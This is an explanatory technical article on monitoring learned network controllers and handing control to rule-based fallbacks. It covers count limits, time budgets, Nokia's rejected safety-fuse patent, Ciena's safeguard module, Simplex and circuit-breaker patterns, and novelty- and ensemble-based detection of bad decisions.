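# Deciding when a learned network controller can no longer be trusted: limits on bad decisions and on decision time

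## Learned decisions in networks and why they need a monitor

A network controller is a program that decides how a communication network handles its traffic, including which path packets take, which connections get through, and how much capacity each customer gets. In most networks, these decisions follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, but in some places a trained machine-learning model now makes them. A model can keep issuing decisions long after they have stopped being good, so some designs add a second, simpler program that watches the model's decisions and hands control to something else when those decisions become too bad or too slow.

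### Controllers and control loops

Switches and routers forward packets, the small units of data that a network carries. For a long time, each device also ran its own control logic, exchanging messages with its neighbours to work out where to send each packet. Software-defined networking moves that logic into a central program, the controller, which fills in a table of instructions on each switch. According to *Research Challenges in Coupling Artificial Intelligence and Network Management* (François et al., 2025), a draft from the Internet Research Task Force's group on network management, the promise of central control is that decisions can draw on complete knowledge of the network, whereas a single switch has only its local view. Central control also means that one bad decision can reach every switch at once.

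A controller usually runs in a loop, in which it measures the state of the network, decides what to change, makes the change, and measures again. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of the field, gives the standard engineering version, which splits the decision into analysis and planning to make four steps: monitor, analyse, plan, and execute. Some loops that tune radio links complete a cycle in milliseconds, while a loop that decides where to run a service may take minutes or hours. Each cycle acts on a network that the previous one has changed, so errors can compound.

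Rules written by hand work well enough while the network is small and changes slowly. In the July 2026 revision of *Research Challenges*, François et al. (2026) note, for example, that conventional methods for computing optimised paths generally do not scale to millions of paths and cannot recompute them in under a second when conditions change. A learned decision-maker, meaning any component whose decisions come from a trained model rather than fixed rules, can often produce a decent approximate answer in the time available.

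### Three learned decisions and what they cost when they go wrong

A learned controller can block suspected attack traffic. A classifier labels each flow (the packets that pass between two programs) as harmless or hostile, and the controller tells the switches to drop the hostile ones. Operators could once identify most traffic by its port number, a field in the packet that indicated the application. When applications began to choose port numbers freely, operators searched packet contents for known patterns instead, until encryption hid the contents. François et al. describe this history, which is a large part of why learned classifiers caught on for this task and reached commercial products, while most other proposals for AI in network management remain prototypes or have run only in simulation. A wrong decision can let an attack through or cut off a legitimate customer. Even if the decision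 to block an attack is correct, packets that reach their target before it is made can't be recalled.

A computer sending data across a network cannot see how much capacity the path has, so it infers this from delays and lost packets and adjusts its sending rate. If the rate is too low, capacity sits idle. If it is too high, packets queue at the slowest link and delay everyone who shares it. Reacting too late does the same damage as choosing the wrong rate. Suppose a sender is using all of a link's 100 megabits per second when the capacity drops to 20, and it takes half a second to react. By then it has sent 40 megabits more than the link could carry, and even if it stops completely, the link needs two seconds to clear the backlog. If the queue cannot hold that much, the packets that do not fit are lost.

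The third case is admission control, where a client asks for access or bandwidth and the controller grants or refuses it. François et al. give the example of an AI system that allocates a flow more bandwidth than the link physically has. Smaller errors also cost money. Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* points out that too little capacity disrupts the service, too much wastes resources, and an operator pays a penalty when it falls short of the performance it guaranteed a customer. The costs of overestimating and underestimating demand differ, but the usual training measures, such as mean squared error, penalize both equally. François et al. note more generally that a model can score well on its own measure and still serve the operator poorly. A late grant also leaves the client waiting, perhaps until it gives up and asks again, and the spare capacity that justified the grant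 may be gone by the time the grant arrives.

Some learned decisions are not urgent. Traffic classification, for example, often feeds reports that nobody reads until the next day, so a slow answer does little harm.

### Why testing beforehand does not settle the matter

A model should be tested thoroughly and deployed only if it passes, but passing establishes less than one might hope.

Part of the trouble is that suppliers train models in a laboratory. A model has to be trained on a broad range of situations, including configurations that break the network, and few operators will offer a live network for that. But François et al. note that the laboratory's network differs from the customer's in basic ways; for example, it may be smaller. The model then has to cope with topologies, routing and traffic that were not in its training data. More varied training data helps, and so do model designs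 that take the network's topology as an input. Engineers can also retrain on data from each customer, but this costs more and the customer has to agree to share the data.

Ericsson, which makes network equipment, recommends that the statistical properties of training data match those of the real world. Engineers can check this when they train the model, but even a perfect match would not last, because users change their habits and the operator adds equipment over the following year. Belter and Głąbowski add a problem specific to control, which is that the model's own actions change the conditions it will face next, as do the actions of other controllers on the same network. Two controllers could each pass their tests and still conflict, for example if one switches off equipment to save energy while the other relies on that equipment to keep delays short.

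Operators can update the model to keep it from going stale, but the updated version is no longer the one they tested, so each update requires fresh evidence that the model works. François et al. list some of the difficulties of learning from live traffic: new data must be labelled in real time, some old data must be chosen for discarding, and the relationship between inputs and right answers may change, which is called concept drift.

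I think the hardest obstacle is that nobody can read the reasons for a decision off the model.

An engineer can read the rule in a rule-based controller and work out what it will do in a case that no test covered. A neural network often has hundreds of thousands of parameters or more, and François et al. observe that such models are very hard to debug when they fail, whereas established network algorithms come with clear guarantees and known ways of tracing faults. Explanation techniques help somewhat. Ericsson describes an energy-saving model whose developers checked which inputs drove its choices before deployment and checked its behaviour again afterwards. But Belter and Głąbowski note that explaining past decisions does not guarantee safe behaviour in new conditions. Opacity also has legal consequences, because the US communications regulator may fine operators when emergency calls fail,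 and investigators then need to know why the system acted as it did.

### How much operators let learned components do

TM Forum, an industry association, grades network autonomy from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). The relevant step here is from Level 3 to Level 4. In the TM Forum text that Nokia hosts, machines at Level 3 assist people and still rely on human oversight, while at Level 4 the network makes decisions itself. The association's March 2026 report, covered in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3. About 21% of survey respondents placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier.

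These grades deserve some suspicion. The same article cites an Accenture study that put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, and TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), executives at Blue Planet, an automation supplier, say that operators claim more automation in public than they admit to in private. Much of the confusion is about what a grade covers. Telecoms Tech News (2026) explains that Level 4 applies to a particular job the network does, so an operator can reach it for one job while people still run everything else.

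That reading also helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting results in Brown (2025), *AIOps Network Operator Survey*. Of 84 people at network operators, 47% said their monitoring and fault-handling operations ran autonomously for specific uses with minimal human oversight. Yet 64% were unlikely to deploy closed-loop automation, or planned to do so only in two to three years. Some operators, then, allow autonomous action, but only for specific uses. For example, Deutsche Telekom has an AI agent that watches its radio network and starts corrective actions itself, according to PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production*. In November 2026, Pearce (2026), *Autonomous networks are one thing*, still described execution without human intervention as a longer-term ambition for the industry as a whole.

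Businesses that run their own networks seem more willing to accept autonomy, though this evidence comes from a supplier's survey. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents are comfortable with high or full autonomy on live networks, but only 24% endorse full autonomy with no human oversight. All 1,396 respondents wanted approval gates and a way to override the system.

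Approval gates work for a change that can wait ten minutes, but not for a sending rate that changes many times a second. For systems that act faster than people can react, Ericsson suggests algorithmic guards that check and constrain the systems' actions. It advises against building those guards on a language model, which an attacker could corrupt.

### Decision-maker, monitor and fallback

The basic arrangement comes from safety-critical control. Belter and Głąbowski describe the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler safety controller that takes over when behaviour becomes unsafe. In a network, the learned decision-maker is normally in control. A separate trust monitor checks its decisions and determines whether it may stay in control. If not, a simpler component called the fallback, which is usually rule-based, takes over. The equipment makers Nokia and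 Ciena have both described similar designs.

A trust monitor checks whether a run of bad decisions means that the model should stop making decisions altogether. A filter on individual outputs can reject a single bad decision, such as granting more bandwidth than the link has, but it leaves the model in charge of the next request.

Here, a "trustworthy" controller is one whose behaviour shows it is fit to stay in control. The term does not describe a model's motives. The monitor cannot distinguish a rate controller with a broken measurement feed from one with a botched update if their decisions look the same. Ericsson uses the word more broadly, to cover ethics and transparency as well as safety and reliability.

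The monitor can apply two kinds of limit. A count limit caps the number or share of flagged decisions, which are those the monitor judges untrustworthy. A time budget sets the longest a decision can take and still be useful, so it catches correct decisions that arrive too late. A trip occurs when a limit is crossed and the monitor switches to the fallback.

A monitor can err in two ways. It can make a false trip, switching to the fallback while the learned decision-maker is working as well as it normally does, or it can trip late or never. The detection delay is the time or number of decisions between the start of a fault and the trip. Suppose an admission controller handles 50 requests a second and develops a fault that makes a fifth of its answers wrong. It will give 100 wrong answers before the fallback takes over if the detection delay is ten seconds, and 6,000 if the delay is ten minutes.

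Stricter limits shorten the delay but generally cause more false trips. The fallback is usually cruder than the model, so each needless switch gives up whatever the model was adding. False trips also frustrate the people who have to investigate them. In Cisco's survey, false positives already took 45% of the time that staff spent investigating alerts, and staff closed 46% of alerts without investigating them. An operator whose monitor trips every night for no good reason will probably loosen its limits or turn it off.

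## How the monitor, the switch and the fallback work together

On 28 December 2023, Nokia applied for a US patent on an arrangement of this kind, which it calls a safety fuse. *Safety Fuse for Machine Learning Trust Management in Internet Protocol Networks*, a page on the patent-tracking site Prosecution Insights, reproduces the examiner's final rejection of the application, which restates its 20 claims (the numbered clauses that define what a patent would cover). The claims list the parts and the order in which they act. Two claims describe a count limit and a time budget.

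### Nokia's safety fuse

In Nokia's claims, a "trust manager" is the component that makes trust decisions about clients and their traffic. The "machine learning trust manager" is therefore the learned decision-maker, not the monitor, and the "deterministic trust manager" is the fallback. The monitor and the switch are separate programs, a trust controller agent that evaluates the model and a selector agent that turns trust managers on and off.

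The trust controller agent measures, in near real time, how the model performs and how others use it. If the model fails to meet a performance threshold, or the agent finds evidence of misuse, it sends an internal alarm to the selector agent, which deactivates the model and activates the fallback. An external alarm that reports misuse has the same effect. Because the selector's response doesn't depend on the cause of the alarm, an operator can add a new source of alarms without changing the selector. However, the claims don't require any check on an external alarm before the selector acts, so one mistaken alarm can turn off a healthy model.

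Under four of the claims, the model fails the performance threshold if:

- it makes a threshold number of untrustworthy decisions (a count limit);
- it cannot make latency-sensitive decisions within a threshold time (a time budget);
- it falls below a threshold level of fairness in sharing bandwidth among clients;
- it lets a threshold number of clients disregard their service level agreements, the contracts that set the terms of each client's service.

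The claims leave the difficult choices to whoever builds the system. They don't define an untrustworthy decision or specify how many are too many. They also don't set a period over which to count, and without one even a healthy model will eventually reach any fixed limit. They give no value for the time limit, and it is unclear whether one late answer makes a model "incapable" or whether it has to be late most of the time. Patent claims are often this broad on purpose, but an engineer could follow all of them and still build a system that switches to the fallback every hour or never.

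In another group of claims, the controller ranks the available trust managers. It scores each one on criteria such as error rate, running time, fairness between clients and compliance with service agreements. It then normalises the scores, so that milliseconds and percentages share a common scale, and weights them by importance. The user's preferences or the application's performance requirements can set the order of importance.

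The claims contain no formula, but a small example shows how the weights can change which component scores higher. Suppose a learned component makes errors 2% of the time and takes 40 milliseconds per decision, while a rule-based one makes errors 6% of the time and takes 5 milliseconds. The accuracy score falls linearly from 1 at no errors to 0 at a 10% error rate, and the speed score falls linearly from 1 at 0 milliseconds to 0 at 50 milliseconds. The learned component then gets 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for speed, and the rule-based one gets 0.4 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 70% of the weight, the learned component scores 0.62 and the rule-based one 0.55. With equal weights, the learned component scores 0.50 and the rule-based one 0.65.

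A weighted total can also hide a failure. If the learned component slows to 50 milliseconds, its speed score drops to zero, but with 70% of the weight on accuracy it still ranks higher, 0.56 to 0.55. Urgent decisions therefore need a time limit separate from the ranking.

### The examiner's objections

The US patent office first rejected the claims in August 2025. Nokia replied on 17 November, and the examiner issued a final rejection on 4 February 2026 on two grounds.

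One of the examiner's objections to Nokia's patent claims was that they cover an abstract idea, which cannot be patented under US law. The examiner compared the switch to "firing an underperforming employee and hiring a replacement who follows established procedures". Nokia had argued that no human mind could observe packet flows at the volumes and speeds of a modern network. The examiner answered that doing a familiar task faster on a computer does not make it patentable, and that "near real-time" does not specify a particular time.

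The examiner also rejected the claims as obvious, combining an earlier application by Bhalla and others, on safeguards for AI-controlled networks, with one by Ren and others on monitoring models in wireless communications. Nokia objected that Bhalla does not cover misuse or near-real-time monitoring, and that the word "trust" never appears in Ren. The examiner found passages in Bhalla on malicious input and on intercepting actions, and held that function matters more than wording. For the time budget, the examiner added a third document, on decisions under strict time constraints. Nokia did not argue separately for the dependent claims, so those covering the count limit and the time budget were rejected with the rest.

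Prosecution Insights still listed the final rejection as the current status when it last updated its page on 19 April 2026. An applicant can respond to a final rejection or appeal it, but the time for a reply ran out on 4 August 2026 at the latest. The rejection does not bear on whether the fuse would work, because patent examiners assess whether an idea is eligible and new. The obviousness finding mostly suggests that the idea's components were already public.

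### Blocking one action instead of replacing the model

The passages the examiner quotes from Bhalla match *Systems and Methods for Safeguarding Artificial Intelligence-Based Network Control* (Ong, Côté and colleagues, 2024), a European patent granted to Ciena in April 2024 that lists Shelly Bhalla among its inventors. In the patent, a safeguard module sits between the AI system and the network controller and allows, blocks or modifies every action the AI system proposes.

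Their reason is that a model can be very accurate nearly all the time but occasionally wildly wrong. They cite a neural network that estimates a property of optical fibre to within 0.2 decibels in more than 99.9% of cases but makes seemingly unbounded errors in the rest. An admission controller that handled 50 requests a second and got one decision in a thousand badly wrong would make such an error every 20 seconds on average. Catching that decision makes more sense than replacing the model, which would also discard the 999 good ones.

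The module can do this by comparing the model with a cruder method that has known error bounds. Suppose the model measures 12 decibels and a calculation based on engineering rules gives 15, plus or minus 4. The model's answer lies between 11 and 19, so the module passes it on. If the model's answer were 4, the module would pass on nothing. This check keeps the model's precision while limiting how wrong an accepted answer can be.

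Sending nothing in place of a blocked action is harmless if the action would have rerouted traffic that was already flowing, but it works less well when a client is waiting for an answer. Ong and colleagues say that the module does not try to work out what the network should do instead, so an operator who uses it to filter admission decisions also needs a default answer for those it blocks. They accept that the module will sometimes block good actions, and suggest that operators may prefer a less efficient network to one that risks a major failure.

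Their description also includes stronger measures. The module can force the AI system to stop acting, possibly with a deterministic algorithm taking its place. It can also make the system roll back to an earlier state, adopt a more conservative reward function, or return to an earlier set of models. The granted claims don't include these options. They cover allowing, blocking and modifying actions, while Nokia's application centres on replacement.

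A filter deals well with rare, isolated errors, but if it misses a fifth of bad actions, a broken model will keep getting that fifth through. A count limit can end a persistent fault like this, though it does little about rare errors. An operator could combine the two by counting each blocked action as a flagged decision and switching to the fallback when the filter has blocked too many. Ciena's text sets thresholds for judging single outputs but doesn't include a count of how many have failed.

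### What Simplex adds: a fallback that engineers have verified

Both designs resemble the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed for physical machines in the 1990s. It pairs an advanced controller with a simpler safety controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, adapts it to neural networks. Engineers must verify in advance that the simpler controller, called the baseline controller, is safe. A decision module hands control to it if the advanced controller proposes an action that would put the machine in a dangerous state.

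No baseline controller can rescue a machine from every situation, so engineers verify it only for a particular set of states. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the machine is in state s and takes action a, and let β(s) be the action the baseline controller would choose in s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of safe states such that f(s, β(s)) is in R whenever s is in R. If the baseline controller takes over while the machine is in R, it can therefore keep the machine there indefinitely. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller whenever the advanced controller proposes an action a for which f(s, a) lies outside R.

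Phan and colleagues illustrate this with a small rover that has to avoid obstacles. Its baseline controller starts by braking as hard as possible, and a rover with speed v and maximum deceleration A travels v²/2A before it stops. At the top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, that distance is 0.2 metres. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a sensor allowance of 0.01 metres gives 0.41 metres, so at top speed the decision module must switch if the next step would bring the rover closer than that to an obstacle.

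Simplex gives a much stronger guarantee than a count limit because it stops the first dangerous proposal before the machine acts on it, whereas a count limit allows some bad decisions by design. But this guarantee requires a reliable prediction of the next state, a full view of the current one, and a verified baseline controller. A network controller usually lacks at least the first two, because its measurements are always slightly out of date and the traffic depends on what millions of people do next.

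The fallback is also easy to overestimate. Nokia calls its fallback deterministic, which means that the same input always produces the same output. That makes it easier to test and debug, but it can still make a bad decision and repeat it whenever the same input occurs. Simplex is stricter and requires evidence that the baseline controller keeps the system safe from any state in which it might take over.

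### What the fallback inherits

The idea of a recoverable region is still useful in networks, because the fallback has to start from whatever the model left behind.

Suppose a learned admission controller has granted 1,150 megabits per second on a link that carries 1,000, and the monitor then trips. A fallback that only refuses new requests can't take back the existing grants. If clients finish at random after ten minutes on average, the overload lasts about another 84 seconds even if the fallback makes no mistakes. The problem is harsher in the artificial pancreas that Phan and colleagues study, where the baseline controller can turn off the insulin pump but can't remove insulin already delivered. They therefore count a state as recoverable only if turning off the pump in that state would keep blood sugar above the dangerous level.

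A network engineer can work out the maximum for the count limit from what the fallback can handle rather than from the model's record. If the fallback can relieve an overload of 100 megabits per second by slowing low-priority traffic, and each bad grant adds at most 5 megabits per second, the monitor has to trip before 20 bad grants are in force.

The fallback also needs information. An admission controller needs a record of which clients already hold bandwidth, and a traffic filter needs a record of which flows the model has blocked and why. If the fallback starts with an empty table, it may grant the same capacity twice. Keeping it running in the background on the same measurements is safer, because it is then up to date when the switch trips. This also reveals a fallback that has gone stale, for example because nobody added a new link to its configuration.

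Another way to prepare is to save the state of the network before each change. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) proposes this for language-model agents that repair routers and switches. It is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards and has not endorsed it. Under the proposal, the agent must save the state of whatever it is about to change, and it must not act if it can't. After the change, it takes fresh measurements. If the problem has not improved, it restores the saved state and calls a human.

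Rollback is attractive for a change to one device, but it is less suitable for a controller that has made hundreds of decisions since the last good state, because traffic has changed and the old settings may no longer fit. Smith and Pai also forbid their agent to make repairs while routing protocols are recalculating paths after a disturbance, since a change at that point can make the instability worse. A trust monitor can't simply adopt this rule, because models are especially likely to fail during a disturbance, and delaying the switch leaves the failing model in control. The operator can instead make the switch less disruptive by having the fallback initially keep existing paths and grants and change only what is causing harm.

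A decision the model made just before the trip may reach a network switch just after it and overwrite the fallback's instructions. Engineers can prevent this by numbering each period of control and having the switches reject any instruction with an old number.

Even a smooth handover usually reduces performance. The rover's baseline controller brakes, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading, and moves off regardless of where the target is. Phan and colleagues found that the baseline controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and that it held control for an average of about 156 time steps, or 16 seconds, in those runs. That is acceptable for a rover that would otherwise crash. A network performs worse for every minute it runs on the fallback, so the operator will want to return control to the model once it is fit to resume.

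The monitor can fail too. Smith and Pai let their agent make changes only while all its parts are healthy. If it loses its AI service or can't notify anyone, it may watch but not act, and if it can't collect measurements, it shuts down. When a safety check itself produces an error, the agent has to treat the action as forbidden. The equivalent rule for a trust monitor would be to switch to the fallback whenever the monitor stops reporting, because a crashed monitor otherwise looks the same as one with nothing to report.

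### Giving control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the baseline controller in the traditional Simplex design stays in control permanently once it takes over, though in some versions a person can re-enable the advanced controller. Nokia's word "fuse" suggests something similar, since someone has to replace a blown fuse, but Nokia does not specify in its claims when a deactivated model may return. Manual return is reasonable if trips are rare. If they are common, someone has to be on duty all night to re-enable the learned controller, and that person will soon do it without checking first.

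The limit for automatically returning control to the model should be stricter than the limit for switching to the fallback. If the two share a limit, control switches back and forth whenever the model's performance is near it. Suppose the monitor counts flagged decisions in successive batches of 100 and switches to the fallback at six or more. While the fallback is in control, the monitor keeps checking the decisions the model would have made. The table compares a shared limit, where the model regains control at five or fewer flagged decisions, with separate limits, where it regains control only at two or fewer.

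| Flagged decisions in the batch | In control afterwards, shared limit | In control afterwards, separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Model | Model |
| 6 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 5 | Model | Fallback |
| 7 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 4 | Model | Fallback |
| 6 | Fallback | Fallback |
| 3 | Model | Fallback |
| 2 | Model | Model |

The shared limit leads to six handovers in eight batches, each with the problems described above, while separate limits lead to two. The drawback of separate limits is that the fallback stays in control after six of the batches instead of three. Nokia's periodic ranking would also cause frequent handovers if the top-ranked component always took over, because small changes in two similar scores would keep reversing their order.

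The rover uses separate limits in this way. At top speed, the decision module takes control from the neural network when an obstacle would come within 0.41 metres, and returns it only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five time steps, so another switch cannot follow immediately. Phan and colleagues report that the exact size of this margin made little difference in their experiments.

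They also retrain the neural network while the baseline controller is in charge. The neural network runs in shadow mode, proposing actions that are not carried out, and the retraining penalises proposals that would have been dangerous. After about 71,000 updates, the rover's neural network proposed a dangerous action in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100, and the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. This improvement is a good reason for the decision module to return control to the neural network. Retraining is harder to apply to a network operator's model, because each update would need fresh testing.

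Software engineers solve a related problem with a pattern called a circuit breaker, which protects a program from a remote service that has stopped working. The terms follow electrical usage, so "closed" is the normal state. While the breaker is closed, requests go to the service and the breaker counts failures. After too many failures it opens, and requests fail immediately or go to a substitute. After a waiting period it becomes half-open and lets a few requests through as a trial. If they succeed, the breaker closes; otherwise it reopens and the wait starts over.

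For a learned decision-maker, closed means the model is in control, open means the fallback is, and half-open means the model makes a small share of live decisions. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a dead service returns an error or nothing at all, whereas a faulty model returns a well-formed but bad answer. The half-open trial is therefore only as reliable as the monitor's ability to recognise bad decisions.

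The trial also has to be long enough. A model that gets a fifth of its decisions wrong still has about an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right, if its errors are independent. It has almost no chance of getting fifty in a row right, but a healthy model with 2% of its decisions flagged would get through fifty without a flag only 36% of the time. A longer trial that allows a few flagged decisions therefore works better than a short one that allows none.

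Separate limits and trial periods deal with chance variation, but not with a model that performs well only because the fallback is in control. Suppose a learned admission controller makes bad decisions whenever a link is more than 80% full. It raises the load by one percentage point a second, the more cautious fallback lowers it at the same rate, and the monitor takes five seconds to detect a change in the model's decisions. The load reaches 85% before the monitor trips and the fallback takes over. By the time the fallback has lowered the load to 75%, the model's shadow decisions have been good for five seconds, so the monitor returns control to the model. The load climbs back to 85% in ten seconds, and the monitor trips again. Control switches between the model and the fallback every ten seconds for as long as demand stays high.

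A stricter return limit on flagged decisions would not break this cycle, because the model does decide well at 75% load. A half-open trial might not either, because a model that handles one request in a hundred barely affects the load. The remedy has to account for how the model will affect the network once it is back in control. For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues simulate the neural network and the patient together, and return control only if no dangerous action occurs in the next ten simulated steps. An equivalent simulation for the admission controller would have to cover more than five seconds to show the load passing 80%, and it would need a reasonably accurate model of demand.

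Where no such simulation exists, the operator can at least limit how many times the model returns to control. Smith and Pai forbid their agent to repeat a failed repair unless a human re-enables it or the problem clears and then recurs. An intermittent fault would repeatedly meet the second condition, but they also cap the agent at three actions on the same target in 24 hours by default. A trust monitor could similarly let the model return automatically after its first two trips in a day, then leave the fallback in control after the third until an engineer has found the cause.

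## How a single decision is judged untrustworthy

Nokia's claims refer to untrustworthy decisions without defining them. To count these decisions against a limit, whoever builds the monitor has to supply a test that each decision passes or fails.

An engineer would check the output of ordinary software against a specification, but learned components rarely have one because they learn from examples. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, name this lack of a specification as one of the main difficulties in monitoring them. A monitor therefore has to rely on less direct evidence: whether the input resembles the training data, how uncertain the model is, whether the decision breaks an explicit rule, and how the decision turned out. The first three are available before the decision takes effect. The outcome is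 the most direct evidence of the four, but it is available only afterwards, and sometimes not at all.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A model is usually most reliable on inputs like those in its training data. Novelty detection draws a boundary around the training data and flags any decision based on an input outside it. If a rate controller trained on links with delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds is used on a satellite link with a delay of 600 milliseconds, novelty detection flags its decisions.

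A crude boundary accepts too many values. Wu and colleagues draw their boundary around the values that neurons inside the network produce, using boxes that run from the smallest value to the largest in each dimension. In one of their examples, five inputs each produce a pair of values. Three pairs have a low first value and a higher second one, such as (0.1, 1.0), and the other two are the reverse, such as (1.0, 0.3). The smallest box around all five also contains (0.9, 0.9), which is far from all of them. Sorting the five points into two groups and drawing a box around each group excludes (0.9, 0.9).

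They also draw separate boxes for inputs the network classified correctly and for those it classified incorrectly. The monitor accepts a new input that falls only in the "correct" boxes, marks it uncertain if it falls in both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. An operator counting flagged decisions then has to decide whether to include the uncertain ones.

Novelty detection flags some good decisions, since a model may perform well in unfamiliar conditions. It also misses bad decisions on familiar inputs. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tested Orca, a learned controller that adjusts how much data a sender may have in transit (its window). When random errors of up to 5% were added to its delay measurements, Orca kept the window small and left much of the link idle. Few novelty detectors would detect errors that small. Even without added errors, Orca sometimes held its window below 50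 when delays were low and the conventional algorithm it builds on suggested more than 100.

A faulty model update is even harder to detect by checking for unfamiliar inputs. The update changes the model but not its inputs, so the monitor has nothing to flag until the model's bad decisions begin to disrupt the network.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Many models attach a probability to each answer, and a monitor could flag answers with low probabilities. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) explains why these probabilities can mislead. A model may report 95% confidence even though the labels in its training data were wrong, and its probabilities tend to reflect resemblance to familiar patterns more than real uncertainty.

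Their own system computes a separate score made up of trust, distrust and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In one version, r pieces of favourable evidence and s pieces of unfavourable evidence give a trust of r/(W + r + s), a distrust of s/(W + r + s) and an uncertainty of W/(W + r + s), where W is a fixed weight. If W is 2, one piece of evidence on each side gives a trust of 0.25, a distrust of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while 49 pieces on each side give 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A single probability would be 50% in both cases, although more evidence could easily settle the first case and probably wouldn't settle the second.

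Another approach is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of a model that differ only in their random starting values, and compare their answers. If the training data were enough to determine the answer, the copies should agree.

### An early experiment with video streaming

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared novelty detection with two kinds of ensemble on video streaming, where a player downloads a video in chunks of about four seconds and picks a quality for each. Playback stalls if the quality is too high, and the picture is needlessly poor if it is too low. The learned decision-maker was Pensieve, a neural network trained by trial and error. The fallback was a simple rule that chooses the quality based on how much video the player has already downloaded.

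They built three versions of Pensieve with a monitor, each using a different signal:

- **Novelty detection.** At each step, the monitor computes the mean and standard deviation of the ten latest throughput measurements. It passes the latest five such pairs (30 for artificial data) to a standard classifier that learns a region containing most of the training data and labels anything else out-of-distribution. After three out-of-distribution verdicts in a row, the fallback takes over.
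- **Policy ensemble.** Five copies of Pensieve each assign a probability to every available quality. The monitor discards the two copies furthest from the average and adds up how far the other three are from their average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between probability distributions.
- **Value ensemble.** There is one Pensieve, but five networks predict how well playback will go from the current state. The monitor again discards the two furthest from the average and measures the spread of the rest.

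In both ensemble versions, the fallback takes over when the variance of the disagreement across the last five steps exceeds a threshold several times in a row.

Stricter thresholds protect better but cause more false trips. To compare the three versions fairly, Rotman and colleagues tuned the ensemble thresholds until all three delivered the same video quality when test conditions matched training. In those conditions, all three did better than the fallback alone but worse than Pensieve without a monitor.

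The versions were then tested on throughput data from a different set than the one used for training. There were six sets: one from a 3G network in Norway, one from a 4G network in Belgium, and four generated from statistical distributions. This gives 30 mismatched pairs of training and test sets. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the performance of choosing qualities at random and 1 is that of the fallback. Pensieve without a monitor usually scored below 1 and sometimes below 0.

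All three monitors improved on Pensieve's worst, mean and median scores. Novelty detection had the best worst-case and mean results, and the value ensemble had the best maximum. The policy ensemble had the best median of the three by a small margin, but its worst result was far below those of the other two, and its mean was lower than that of random choice.

Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies of Pensieve had learned different but equally good ways to stream video. The copies would then disagree even in familiar conditions, and the calibration would have to set the threshold so high that the monitor missed real trouble. Value ensembles are less affected because good policies can choose different actions and still lead to similar results, as noted in the slides for *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems*, the workshop version of the work.

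Novelty detection was also the fastest to train and run. Training took less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each copy of Pensieve and four for each value network. A check took about 0.5 milliseconds, compared with 3 for the policy ensemble and 4 for the value ensemble. All three check times are negligible for a player that decides every few seconds.

The ranking is less secure because only two of the 30 pairs go from one real network to the other, while the remaining 28 involve artificial data. The fallback also beat Pensieve in most mismatched conditions, which favours the signal that switches most quickly, so a weaker fallback could change the order. Rotman and colleagues scored video quality rather than individual verdicts, so it is unclear how many flagged decisions were bad.

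### When an ensemble agrees on the wrong answer

Later work is more favourable to policy ensembles, at least for choosing a model before deployment. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that good decision rules resemble each other, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. They use verification software to find the largest disagreement between each pair of models over a given range of inputs. They then discard the quarter of the models that disagree most with the others, and repeat. An earlier version, *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), applied this method to 16 copies of Aurora, a learned congestion controller. All 16 did well in training conditions, and the method removed all nine that did poorly in unfamiliar ones.

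This seems to contradict the suspicion that good policies can differ widely, and Schapira is an author of both studies. Part of the explanation may be that video streaming allows more good strategies than Aurora's task. The two methods also use disagreement differently. Amir and colleagues only need to rank models against each other, so some disagreement among all of them does no harm. A monitor needs a fixed threshold for each live decision, and background disagreement raises that threshold.

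Agreement among ensemble members can also be misleading. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that when members converge on similar solutions, the estimated uncertainty is low even if their shared prediction is wrong.

Networks can disagree less even as their predictions get worse. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block, then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual level, but disagreement between the networks fell by about a quarter. A detector based on disagreement flagged 2% of the runs on the slippery floor, fewer than the 5% it would flag by mistake on a normal floor. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement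 more than any change in friction did.

The three neural networks made little use of how the block responded to being pushed, which would reveal a slippery floor. Since all three neglected the same evidence, Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied ensemble to help. Controllers in communication networks could easily have the same problem. If five admission controllers all read a link's capacity from a configuration file and a fault halves the real capacity, all five will agree to grant too much bandwidth.

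### Explicit rules

A rule tests the proposed decision itself, so it does not matter why the model went wrong. Some rules are simple, such as never granting a flow more bandwidth than the link has. Yang and colleagues propose that a congestion controller should not enlarge its window if the queueing delay has stayed above a set multiple of the round-trip time. They use rules like this to train controllers that provably obey them over large ranges of inputs, but a monitor could also check live decisions against the same rules.

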